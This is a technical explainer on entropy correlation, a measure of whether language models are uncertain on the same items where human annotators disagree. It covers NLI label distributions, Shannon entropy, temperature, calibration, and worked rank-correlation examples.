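# Entropy correlation as a test of whether language models know when people would disagree

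## Label disagreement, model probabilities and entropy

Entropy correlation tests whether a language model is least certain about the questions on which people disagree most. Researchers ask a group of people and a model the same questions and measure the spread of each side's answers with Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. They then check whether questions with more spread in the human answers also tend to have more spread in the model's. The test comes from natural language processing, where annotators label large collections of text and developers train and score software on those labels.

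One such collection contains a picture caption about a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. Annotators had to decide whether the sentence "The person is falling to safety with the parachute" follows from the caption. Three of the original five said yes, and two thought the caption leaves the matter open. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, then gave the same item to 100 other people, who split 50 to 50. Both answers are reasonable, since a parachute is usually a safe way down but the caption mentions no danger to escape.

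To test whether a model could have predicted that split, we need the probability it gives to each answer and a way to compare the spread of those probabilities with the spread of people's answers. The model's single best answer is not enough, because the two answers were equally popular.

### What annotators disagree about

The parachute item belongs to a task called natural language inference (NLI), in which an annotator reads a text, the premise, and a statement, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely correct, "contradiction" if it makes it definitely incorrect, and "neutral" if it does neither. Nie and colleagues gathered 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items on which only three of five annotators had agreed. The items came from two large English NLI collections, SNLI and MNLI. Research on disagreement often uses the resulting dataset,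 ChaosNLI, because 100 labels show how annotators split far better than five do.

The share of annotators who choose each answer is the item's label distribution. For the parachute item it is 0.5 entailment, 0.5 neutral and 0 contradiction. Most datasets keep only the majority label, the answer with the most votes, which loses much of this information. Another ChaosNLI item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether she is listening to music. Its first five annotators also voted three to two for entailment, yet 93 of the next 100 people chose neutral. So the same three-to-two vote occurred both where people were evenly split and where nearly all of them chose neutral. When Nie and colleagues relabelled items from SNLI and MNLI, the majority label changed for about 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

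*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the competing views cannot all be valid. The definition excludes errors such as slips of attention, but the label distribution in a real dataset includes both errors and plausible differences.

Some label disagreement comes from the text. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined several hundred MNLI items in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. In one item, a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, is too small because only about 40,000 people squeezed in. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three annotators chose entailment, two chose contradiction and nobody chose neutral. The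 speaker clearly thinks the place is small, but 40,000 is a large crowd by most standards, and "many" has no fixed threshold.

Loose or incomplete instructions can also cause disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe found items that ask whether one question follows from another, although a question is neither true nor false and the guidelines gave no rule for such cases. In tasks such as spotting hate speech, loose instructions leave room for annotators' own values. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts in three groups of 20. Average agreement was 93.7% in the group given detailed guidelines. It was 72.5% in the group given a short definition of hate speech, close to the 73.9% in the group asked for its personal feeling about each post. The short definition evidently left people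 to apply their own views.

This result is hard to reconcile with Nie and colleagues' remark that the level of human agreement is an intrinsic property of an item, because the posts were identical in all three groups. Xu and Jurgens (2026) likewise note in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, that a text can be clear under one task formulation and ambiguous under another. A fair comparison should therefore give the model the same instructions as the annotators.

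Some disagreement also comes from carelessness. Nie and colleagues screened their NLI annotators with five easy items, and about 40% failed. Those who passed kept meeting hidden check items as they worked, and lost access if their accuracy on them fell below 75%. Careful annotators make mistakes too. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label 500 ChaosNLI items and explain every label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. On 188 items (37.6%), there was at least one label for which every annotator who had chosen it rejected their own explanation. Removing those labels cut the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so a substantial part of the variation remained.

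Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement with an error that has three parts:

error = β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

Here β<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of item j, ρ<sub>i</sub> is a stable tendency of annotator i, such as expertise or bias, and σ<sub>ijt</sub> is whatever affected that annotator on occasion t, such as fatigue or distraction. An extension of the model covers tasks on which each annotator may have a different true answer. Separating these terms matters for the entropy test because a language model can use only what its input contains. The text may show that an item is hard, and a description of the annotators may help the language model estimate their stable tendencies, but neither shows which annotators were tired.

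These parts are difficult to separate in practice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The annotators changed their answers about a quarter of the time. The researchers had expected ambiguous items to produce unstable answers, and subjective items to produce stable answers that differ from person to person. But two trained researchers could barely agree on which items were ambiguous and which were subjective, and their classifications did not explain the agreement rates. The study was small, and it used items with known disagreement, so the one-quarter figure probably overstates how unstable ordinary labels are.

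### Shannon entropy

Entropy turns a label distribution into a single number. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, developed the measure for the study of messages and communication channels. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of annotators who chose answer k, then

H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub>

where the sum runs over all possible answers and an answer that nobody chose adds zero. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit.

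Suppose five annotators all choose entailment. The only share is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and so H = 0. If they vote three to two, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4:

H = −(0.6 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.6 + 0.4 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.4) ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 ≈ 0.97 bits

A four-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.72 bits. An even split between two answers has 1 bit, and an even split among all three NLI labels has the maximum for that task, about 1.58. The parachute and headphones items both had 0.97 bits after five votes. After 100 votes, the parachute item had 1 bit and the headphones item only 0.37.

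Entropy does not depend on which answer got which share. Three votes for entailment and two for neutral give the same entropy, 0.97 bits, as three for contradiction and two for entailment.

The entropy formula works for any set of probabilities. Human entropy is the entropy of the annotators' label distribution on one item, and model entropy is the entropy of a model's probability distribution over the same answers.

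### How a model assigns probabilities

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p<sub>k</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>k</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>

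If a prompt ends by asking for A, B or C, a researcher can take the model's probabilities for those three tokens and rescale them to add up to one, which gives the model's label distribution. Some providers do not disclose these probabilities, so researchers may instead ask the same question many times and count the answers to get a sampled distribution.

The outcome then depends on a setting called temperature, T, which divides every score before the softmax. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits. At T = 0.5 they are about 0.99 and 0.01, and the entropy is near 0.1 bits. The same answer remains more likely at all three temperatures. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature always raises the entropy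 of a choice among fixed answers, unless the answers are already equally likely. They also warn that a higher temperature may not make the text a language model generates more diverse.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) samples models repeatedly but rejects treating the samples as a panel of simulated annotators. People differ in perception, background and the context they bring to a text. Samples vary more at a higher temperature because the experimenter has flattened the single set of scores they all come from.

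Training changes the scores. A base model has learned only to predict text, usually from a very large collection. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower goal. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning that rewards preferred answers. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on labelled examples of one task, so that it outputs a probability for each label directly. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa this way on more than 900,000 NLI pairs.

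### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.9, about 90% of them are correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks had become worse calibrated even as they made fewer mistakes, and that adjusting the temperature was often the most effective remedy. According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step written reasoning both make calibration worse. Unlike entropy correlation, calibration requires a correct answer for every item,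 and in practice this is often the majority label. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) reject that choice for items on which people split.

An old statistical distinction complicates this, however. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. More study of the parachute caption will not reveal whether the person is escaping danger, because the caption does not contain that information. Chew and colleagues give a different kind of example, the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, which is true and clearly worded. In their example, an annotator with medical expertise labels it true every time and another annotator labels it false every time. A panel with equal numbers of both would have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the parachute item. A model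 that had never learned the fact and gave each answer a probability of one half would also have an entropy of 1 bit, but only because of its own ignorance, and not because it had any information about people.

### Why the test matters

Models are replacing annotators, largely because they are cheap. Nie and colleagues spent about a month collecting 464,500 human labels and paid up to 50 cents for every ten labels, which comes to roughly $23,000 at the maximum rate. Inoshita and colleagues put the cost of 640,000 model responses at about $400. If a model is equally confident whether or not people agree, the cheaper dataset won't show which items people disagree about.

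Developers also use models to judge other models' answers. If a judge gives a firm verdict where people would disagree, its score hides that disagreement, and training or ranking systems on the score favours one side. Unclear instructions add to the problem. Xu and Jurgens report that such instructions lead to different interpretive strategies when models act as judges.

A labelling project with a limited budget must also decide which items to send to people. If model entropy ranked items in roughly the same order as human entropy, the project could let a model label everything and pay people to check the items with the highest entropy. Only the order matters here, which is one reason researchers usually report Spearman's rho, a correlation computed on ranks. Models' labels have also been least dependable on disputed items. The fine-tuned models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 matched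 the majority label about 90% of the time where people agreed most, but only about half the time where they agreed least. If the ranking is poor, the project pays people to confirm easy labels, while disputed items enter the dataset with a single confident label from the model.

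## How the entropy correlation is computed

Computing an entropy correlation takes six steps:

1. Ask several people to label every item.
2. Turn each item's votes into a label distribution and compute the human entropy.
3. Get the model's distribution over the same labels.
4. Compute the model entropy.
5. Rank the items by human entropy, then rank them by model entropy.
6. Correlate the two sets of ranks.

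The result is Spearman's rho, which is 1 when both rankings put the items in the same order, −1 when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Studies calculate it in nearly the same way, but the model's distribution can come from four different sources.

### Where the model's distribution comes from

The most direct way to compute a model's entropy is from the probabilities it assigns to the answer tokens. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) gave NLI items to 13 vision-language models. The prompt listed the labels as options A, B and C, and the researchers used each model's probabilities for the three letters. Models often favour a particular letter or position, so the researchers shuffled the letters for each item. Shuffling keeps such a preference from favouring one label across the dataset, but the preference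 can still distort the entropy of a single item.

Repeated sampling needs only the model's written answers. Inoshita and colleagues sampled each model ten times per text at each of four temperatures. Ten answers give a coarse estimate of entropy. The smallest possible value above zero is 0.47 bits, which occurs when nine answers agree and one differs. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.98 will produce ten identical answers about 82% of the time, giving a sampled entropy of zero.

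A researcher can also ask a model to state the distribution directly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what proportion of human annotators would give a text the positive label, such as "hate speech". A model answering this question is predicting other people's labels, whereas a model that picks A, B or C is doing the annotators' own task. Sampling prompts can also be about other people's labels. When Ni and colleagues sampled answers, they asked for the most likely human label. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the majority label every time, even where people had split 60 to 40, so its entropy would be zero.

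Finally, the researcher can have several models answer once each and count their answers as votes. The entropy then measures disagreement between models, and it can be high even if every model gives its own answer a probability close to 1.

These distributions can differ widely for the same item. A model may give "entailment" a probability of 0.95 when it labels an item but estimate, when asked, that 60% of people would choose that label. A reported correlation therefore applies to one way of questioning the model. Ni and colleagues mostly got better results from stated distributions than from sampled ones.

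### A worked example

Suppose five annotators label five NLI items. Five votes can split among three labels in five ways, ignoring which label gets which count, and each split occurs once in this example. The model's probabilities come from its answer tokens and follow the same label order as the votes.

| Votes | Human entropy (bits) | Human rank | Model probabilities | Model entropy (bits) | Model rank |
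|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0-0 | 0 | 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.161 | 1 |
| 4-1-0 | 0.722 | 2 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 1.076 | 4 |
| 3-2-0 | 0.971 | 3 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.541 | 2 |
| 3-1-1 | 1.371 | 4 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.295 | 5 |
| 2-2-1 | 1.522 | 5 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.748 | 3 |

For the 4-1-0 item, the three labels contribute 0.360, 0.500 and 0.216 bits to the model entropy, for a total of 1.076 bits. This is the second-highest value in the model's column, so the item gets rank 4.

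When no two items share a rank, there is a short formula for rho. Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd<sup>2</sup> / (n(n<sup>2</sup> − 1))

The differences are 0, 2, −1, 1 and −2, and their squares add up to 10. With n = 5, rho is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

Two items account for most of the shortfall. People disagreed most about the 2-2-1 item, but the model gives one label a probability of 0.85 there. The model's probabilities are more spread out on the 4-1-0 item than on three of the other four items, even though people nearly agreed on it.

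Swapping the first and third probabilities on every item makes the model's most probable label one with the fewest votes. On the unanimous item, the model now gives 0.98 to a label that nobody chose. Entropy doesn't depend on which label has which probability, so the model entropies and their ranks stay the same, and rho is still 0.5. Rho therefore can't distinguish the two models, although the original model's most probable label matches the majority label on all four items that have one, and the swapped model's matches on none.

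Some studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the entropies themselves follow a straight line. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. In the worked example, Pearson's correlation is 0.66, noticeably higher than rho. Most of that correlation comes from the unanimous item, whose human and model entropies are both far below average. The size of such differences affects Pearson's correlation but not rho. The two can be closer in real data. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, fine-tuned models on the ChaosNLI label distributions and tested them on 467 other items from the dataset. Pearson's correlation was 0.643 and Spearman's was 0.611.

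### Ties, logarithms and normalisation

In a real dataset, many items share a vote pattern, so their entropies tie. Riedler and colleagues collected five labels for each of 225 NLI items. The vote was unanimous on 105 items, 4-1-0 on 68, 3-2-0 on 39, 3-1-1 on nine and 2-2-1 on four. Tied items get the average of the ranks they occupy. The 105 unanimous items all have rank 53, midway between 1 and 105, and the 68 items with a single dissenter have rank 139.5. The short formula is not exact when there are ties, so researchers compute Pearson's correlation on the averaged ranks.

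Ties also lower the best possible score. Token probabilities rarely produce exact ties, so a model's ranking spreads the unanimous items over many ranks, while the human ranking gives them all rank 53. With these counts, even a model that put every unanimous item below every 4-1-0 item, and so on up the scale, would reach a rho of only about 0.93. The median rho across the models was 0.235 on these items, so ties explain little of the shortfall. The small number of annotators is a separate problem, since a larger panel would probably find some dissent on many of the 105 unanimous items.

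If the human entropies or the model entropies are the same for every item, rho is undefined, because the calculation divides by the variation in their ranks, which is zero. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* when one of their fine-tuned models gave the same output for every test item in a hate speech dataset.

The base of the logarithm does not affect the correlation. Switching from base 2 to natural logarithms multiplies every entropy by about 0.69, and multiplying a list by a positive number changes neither its ranks nor its Pearson correlation with another list. For the same reason, the correlation is unaffected by normalisation, which divides each entropy by log K, where K is the number of possible labels, so that the maximum becomes 1. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of image labels,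 normalises both human and model entropy. Riedler and colleagues normalised only the model's and left the human entropy in bits. This does not affect rho, but the difference between the two entropies would be meaningless.

Normalisation can change how items rank when they have different numbers of possible answers. An even split on a yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit. An even split among three options of a four-option question has 1.58 bits, so that question ranks higher. After normalisation the values are 1 and 0.79, and the yes-or-no question ranks higher. Both orders are valid, because raw entropy measures how spread out the answers are, while normalised entropy measures how close that spread comes to the maximum for the question.

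### Variance correlation on yes-or-no items

On yes-or-no tasks, some researchers measure disagreement by variance. If a share p of annotators says yes, the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero when everyone agrees and 0.25 when people split evenly. The variance correlation is the Pearson correlation between the human variance and the model's variance across items. Ni and colleagues used it for hate speech, for three groups of emotions and for preferences between chatbot answers.

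With two labels, variance and entropy rank items in the same order. Each is highest at p = 0.5, falls steadily as p moves towards 0 or 1, and has the same value at p and 1 − p. Spearman's rho would therefore be the same with either measure.

Pearson's correlation usually differs between variance and entropy, because entropy rises faster when the first few people dissent. When 10% of people dissent, variance is at 36% of its maximum and entropy is at 47%. Suppose the shares of yes answers on three items are 0, 0.1 and 0.5 among people, and 0, 0.4 and 0.5 for the model. Disagreement increases in the same order for both, so Spearman's rho is 1 with either measure, but Pearson's correlation is 0.80 for the variances and 0.86 for the entropies. A variance correlation from one paper is therefore not directly comparable with a Pearson entropy correlation from another, even if both papers use the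 same data.

### Temperature can change the order

A higher temperature raises the model entropies, but it changes rho only if it also changes the order of the items. With two labels it cannot. If Δ is the difference between the two labels' scores, the probability of the favourite label is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>)

Dividing every Δ by the same T leaves their order unchanged, so an item with a larger Δ has a lower entropy at every temperature. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that two-label probabilities keep their order across items when T changes.

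With three labels, changing the temperature can change which item has the higher entropy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses two items, with scores of −2, −3 and −3 and of 0, −0.1 and −3, to show that a temperature change can reverse which item has the more probable top label. The order of their entropies can reverse too. At T = 1, the first item has an entropy of 1.41 bits and the second 1.14 bits. At T = 0.5, the entropies are 0.96 and 1.01 bits. The first item has one clear favourite, and lowering the temperature takes probability away from both runners-up. The second has two leading labels that stay almost level, so its entropy stays near the 1 bit of an even two-way split.

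The paper treats such reversals as very rare, at least for top-label confidence. In Kohli's experiment, choosing the best single temperature for a model trained on majority labels raised the Pearson entropy correlation only from 0.487 to 0.491. This was a weak test because the chosen temperature, about 1.05, was so close to 1.

Entropy estimated from repeated samples can depend on the sampling temperature. At temperature zero, a model nearly always repeats its top answer, so the samples contain little information about the probabilities of the other answers. Inoshita and colleagues found that rho for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.114 at temperature zero to 0.209 at 0.3, then stayed level up to 1. For GPT-5.4-mini, rho stayed between 0.209 and 0.219 over the same range.

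### The entropy gap and distribution distances

A model could have exactly one tenth of the human entropy on every item. Its rho would be 1, although it would be nearly certain about items that split people evenly. To detect this, Baan and colleagues proposed the entropy gap, which they call the human entropy calibration error:

entropy gap = model entropy − human entropy

The gap is positive when the model is too undecided and negative when it is too decided. In the worked example the gaps are 0.16, 0.35, −0.43, −0.08 and −0.77, so the model is too decided on the three items with the most disagreement. The average is only −0.15, because positive and negative gaps partly cancel. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) avoids this cancellation by averaging the absolute values, which gives 0.36 here.

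The sign of the average entropy gap still shows whether a model is too certain (negative) or too uncertain (positive). Baan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on NLI and then set its temperature to 2, the value that gave the lowest expected calibration error. The average gap on ChaosNLI items went from −0.26 to 0.12, which means the adjustment overcorrected.

Like rho, the entropy gap does not depend on which label the model favours. Swapping the probabilities in the worked example leaves every gap unchanged. A distribution distance compares the two sides label by label. The simplest is total variation, where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of people who chose label k and q<sub>k</sub> is the model's probability for it:

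TV = ½ Σ |p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>|

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the 3-2-0 item, the model's second label would have to gain 0.30 from the first label and 0.02 from the third, so the total variation is 0.32. The average across the five items is 0.20. After the swap, the average is 0.76, while rho is still 0.5.

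The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q). It equals the entropy of that average minus the average of the two entropies:

JS = H(m) − ½(H(p) + H(q))

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no label in common. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. For the 2-2-1 item, the divergence is 0.16 and the distance is 0.41. Researchers abbreviate both as "JSD". Inoshita et al. and Kurniawan et al. mean the divergence, while Nie et al. and Riedler et al. mean the distance. Readers cannot convert a published average of one exactly into an average of the other, because the average of square roots is not the square root of the average.

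Kurniawan and colleagues doubt that entropy correlation is a good measure. They point out that many different predictions can reach a perfect score, and they tested the measure against the judgment of practising lawyers. The lawyers read descriptions of legal problems, compared the outputs of differently trained models and chose the more accurate list of relevant areas of law. The researchers scored the training methods by the lawyers' choices and checked which of six measures gave similar results. For RoBERTa models, entropy correlation was the only measure without a statistically significant relationship to the lawyers' scores. Its correlation with those scores was 0.34, compared with 0.80 for a measure of the overlap between the two distributions. For LLaMA models, none of the six measures had a significant relationship to the scores. But the lawyers were judging which labels were right,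 which entropy does not measure. The result is a good reason not to use entropy correlation alone, but the experiment did not test whether entropy correlation identifies the items that people disagree about.

A distance can also mislead when the goal is to choose which items people should check. Ni and colleagues give an example in which 33% of people say yes to one item and 40% to another. One model predicts 40% and 33%, and a second predicts 15% and 40%. The first model has a smaller mean error, 7 percentage points against 9, but it puts the two items in the wrong order, so the second model is the better guide for that choice. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports an entropy correlation alongside a distance for this reason.

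## What matching uncertainty can and cannot prove

A classifier that gave every label exactly the share of votes that people gave it would have an entropy correlation of 1, and its entropy gap and its distance from the human label distributions would be zero on every item. Yet it would score as badly calibrated on the usual test. Baan and colleagues made this argument in 2022, and it is a strong reason to compare models with people item by item. The results can still be hard to interpret, because a model may match human uncertainty without any information about people, or have that information and give a firm answer anyway.

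### Why a perfect copy of human opinion looks miscalibrated

If 60% of people label each of 100 items "neutral" and 40% label it "entailment", a classifier that matches these proportions exactly gives neutral a probability of 0.6 on every item. Neutral is the majority label, so the calibration test counts all 100 answers as correct. Confidence is 60% and accuracy is 100%, which gives a calibration error of 0.40. The classifier could reduce this error only by giving neutral a higher probability than the share of people who chose it.

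Baan and colleagues checked the argument on the roughly 1,500 ChaosNLI items that come from SNLI. They built the perfect classifier, which they call an oracle, from the 100 votes on each item and compared it with their fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model from 2019. RoBERTa's expected calibration error was lower, and so better, at 0.14 against the oracle's 0.25, although its probabilities were much further from people's votes. The oracle's accuracy was 100%, so its error is 1 minus its average confidence, which means the majority label had about 75% of the votes on average.

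Raising the temperature to 2, a value the researchers had tuned on these same items, cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the mean total variation distance from the human distributions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. RoBERTa's accuracy was 74%, so an error of 0.03 puts its average confidence between 71% and 77%, close to the average majority share of 75%. After scaling, RoBERTa's confidence was about right on average, but its probabilities on individual items were still far from people's. Scaling made both very large mismatches and near-exact matches rarer.

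To judge how large these mismatches were, the researchers twice drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used the vote shares as predictions. The two sets of predictions had almost the same distribution of errors, with a total variation distance of 0.022. The distance between the error distributions of one of these sets and the scaled RoBERTa was 0.454, so the noise in a 20-person panel is far too small to explain RoBERTa's errors.

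RoBERTa is far behind current models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well today's models match people. But the argument about the oracle does not depend on RoBERTa. When people disagree, measuring calibration against the majority label penalises a model for correctly predicting the split.

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, found a similar conflict when they trained classifiers to label Reddit comments with 28 emotions. The method closest to the annotators had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.49 bits from their label distributions and a calibration error of 0.19. The best-calibrated method had a calibration error of 0.06 but a divergence of about 0.52 bits. They treat the higher calibration error as a consequence of matching the annotators more closely. But 0.49 bits is still a large divergence,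 so some of the calibration error may be ordinary underconfidence.

### What else could produce a high correlation

We would expect a high entropy correlation if a model knew where people would disagree, but we might also expect one if the same texts were hard for both people and models. A tangled sentence or a rare word can lead people to choose different labels and a model to spread its probability across those labels. The model's uncertainty would then come from its own difficulty with the text.

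Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared 29 fine-tuned models with the ChaosNLI votes. For the smaller models, all versions of BERT, human entropy and average model entropy had a rho of 0.39 on the SNLI items and −0.01 on the MNLI items. Human entropy correlated more strongly with how little probability the models had given the reference label during training, with a rho of 0.44 on SNLI and 0.11 on MNLI. So the items that people disagreed about were often hard for the models to learn, at least on SNLI. But part of this relationship is automatic, because when people split evenly, the reference label is close to a coin toss and even a very good model will often miss it.

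To separate difficulty from disagreement, researchers would need hard texts with one clear answer, such as a long legal clause, and plain texts on which people split. If shared difficulty explains the correlation, model entropy should be high on the legal clause and low on the plain but disputed text. People who only want to find disputed items for a labelling project may not care about the explanation, but they should still expect the correlation to weaken if a better model can easily read texts that confuse people.

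Surface cues such as length could also produce the correlation. In a particular dataset, people may disagree more about items with longer premises, and a model's probabilities may happen to be flatter after longer prompts. Comparing only items of similar length would test this, but editing the items is a better test because it also holds most other cues constant. In the earlier example, 40,000 people squeezed into a stadium, and the hypothesis was "It doesn't hold many people." Changing "many" to "100" barely changes the length but makes the hypothesis clearly false. If people now agree and the model's entropy does not fall, the model was probably not responding to the vagueness of "many".

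A model can also get a high correlation just by identifying which labels are plausible. If a model gives equal probability to every label that at least one annotator chose, its entropy depends only on the number of those labels, so it is the same for a four-to-one vote as for a three-to-two vote. Yet on the 225 items that Riedler and colleagues collected, with five votes each, this model would reach a rho of 0.96. This is higher than the 0.93 calculated earlier for a model with no ties, because this model's entropies tie on all the unanimous items, as the human entropies do.

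The control is to calculate rho separately for items with the same number of chosen labels. On the 107 items with exactly two, the imaginary model always has an entropy of 1 bit, so its rho is undefined. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows why splitting up the items matters for a related measure, agreement between labels. On MNLI, the agreement between Claude Sonnet 3's majority label and the human majority was 0.72 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between people was 0.70, so the model seemed to do as well as a person. But the overall figure hid the model's mistakes on the 58% of items where people were unanimous. On those items the model scored only 0.83, while people scored 1 by definition.

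Finally, researchers may have trained the model on human label distributions. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* argues that these are the correct training target when people genuinely disagree, and a model trained this way may be useful for predicting disagreement. A high correlation from such a model shows that the training worked, but not that the model could predict disagreement before that training, even if the test items are new.

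Comparing a model trained on label distributions with one trained only on majority labels shows how much the distributions contributed. In Kohli's experiment, they raised the Pearson entropy correlation from 0.49 to 0.64, so most of the correlation was there without them. Inoshita and Ueno found no such benefit. They correlated average model uncertainty with annotator disagreement across 23 emotions, and rho was 0.49 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.78) after training on distributions and 0.56 (0.14 to 0.84) after training on majority labels. With only 23 emotions, that difference could easily be chance.

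Where the distributions come from also matters. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) trained small networks to recognise digits. Networks trained on people's label distributions became uncertain about the same images as people, while those trained on computer-generated distributions did not. A large language model's training text may also have included published votes, such as those in ChaosNLI. Testing the model on items that people labelled after its training ended would rule this out.

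### What a low correlation could mean

A model can be nearly certain of its own label and still estimate, when asked, that many people would choose another, just as a person can hold a firm view and know that others disagree. Asking the same model for both its own label and an estimate of how people would answer would show whether a low correlation comes from missing information about disagreement or from the way the model answers.

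Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, trace the problem to a disagreement over what a model's probabilities represent. Some researchers read them as the model's confidence that an answer is right, and others as the shares of people who would give each answer. Equal probabilities could therefore mean that every answer is reasonable or that nobody should trust the prediction. The paper recommends using the probabilities to represent people's views and building a separate mechanism to predict the model's errors. A low entropy correlation is a failure only if the probabilities were supposed to represent people's views.

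Some evidence suggests that models can recognise an unclear question without showing it in their answers. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. Five models almost never asked for clarification of the vague questions, and usually chose one reading and answered as if the question were clear. The researchers also tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on a mixture of clear and vague questions. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B, asking the model how confident it was worked best. This suggests that these two models had information about vagueness that their answer probabilities did not fully reflect. However, the mixture also included wrong answers to clear questions, so stated confidence may have done well partly by identifying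 those.

On factual questions, a low correlation can be a good sign. Suppose half of a panel thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the other half correctly chooses Canberra. The human entropy is 1 bit, while a model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits. On a dataset of such questions, a model that gives every correct answer a probability near 1 will have entropies near zero. Their order will depend on tiny differences in probability, so rho could be close to zero. To match people better, the model would have to give correct answers a lower probability.

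Researchers should therefore separate questions with a checkable answer from questions of judgment, and report accuracy alongside rho for the factual ones. The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart. In NLI, Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that more than a third of their items had at least one label that the annotators who chose it later rejected. A model that gave those mistaken labels no probability would judge the text better, but its entropy might match that of the original votes less well.

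### Individual doubt and group disagreement

Human entropy doesn't distinguish between people who are unsure and people who disagree. If 100 people all waver over the parachute item and could choose either label on any given day, they may split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. The vote would be the same if 50 people were convinced that the answer is entailment and the other 50 were convinced that it is neutral. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases.

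A standard formula separates the two situations. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use it for model predictions, but it works equally well for people. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probabilities with which person i would choose each label if we could ask many times, and let p̄ be the average of these across the panel:

H(p̄) = average of H(p<sub>i</sub>) + [H(p̄) − average of H(p<sub>i</sub>)]

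The average of H(p<sub>i</sub>) measures variation within each person, and the part in brackets measures differences between people. The formula gives 1 + 0 for the wavering panel and 0 + 1 for the convinced panel.

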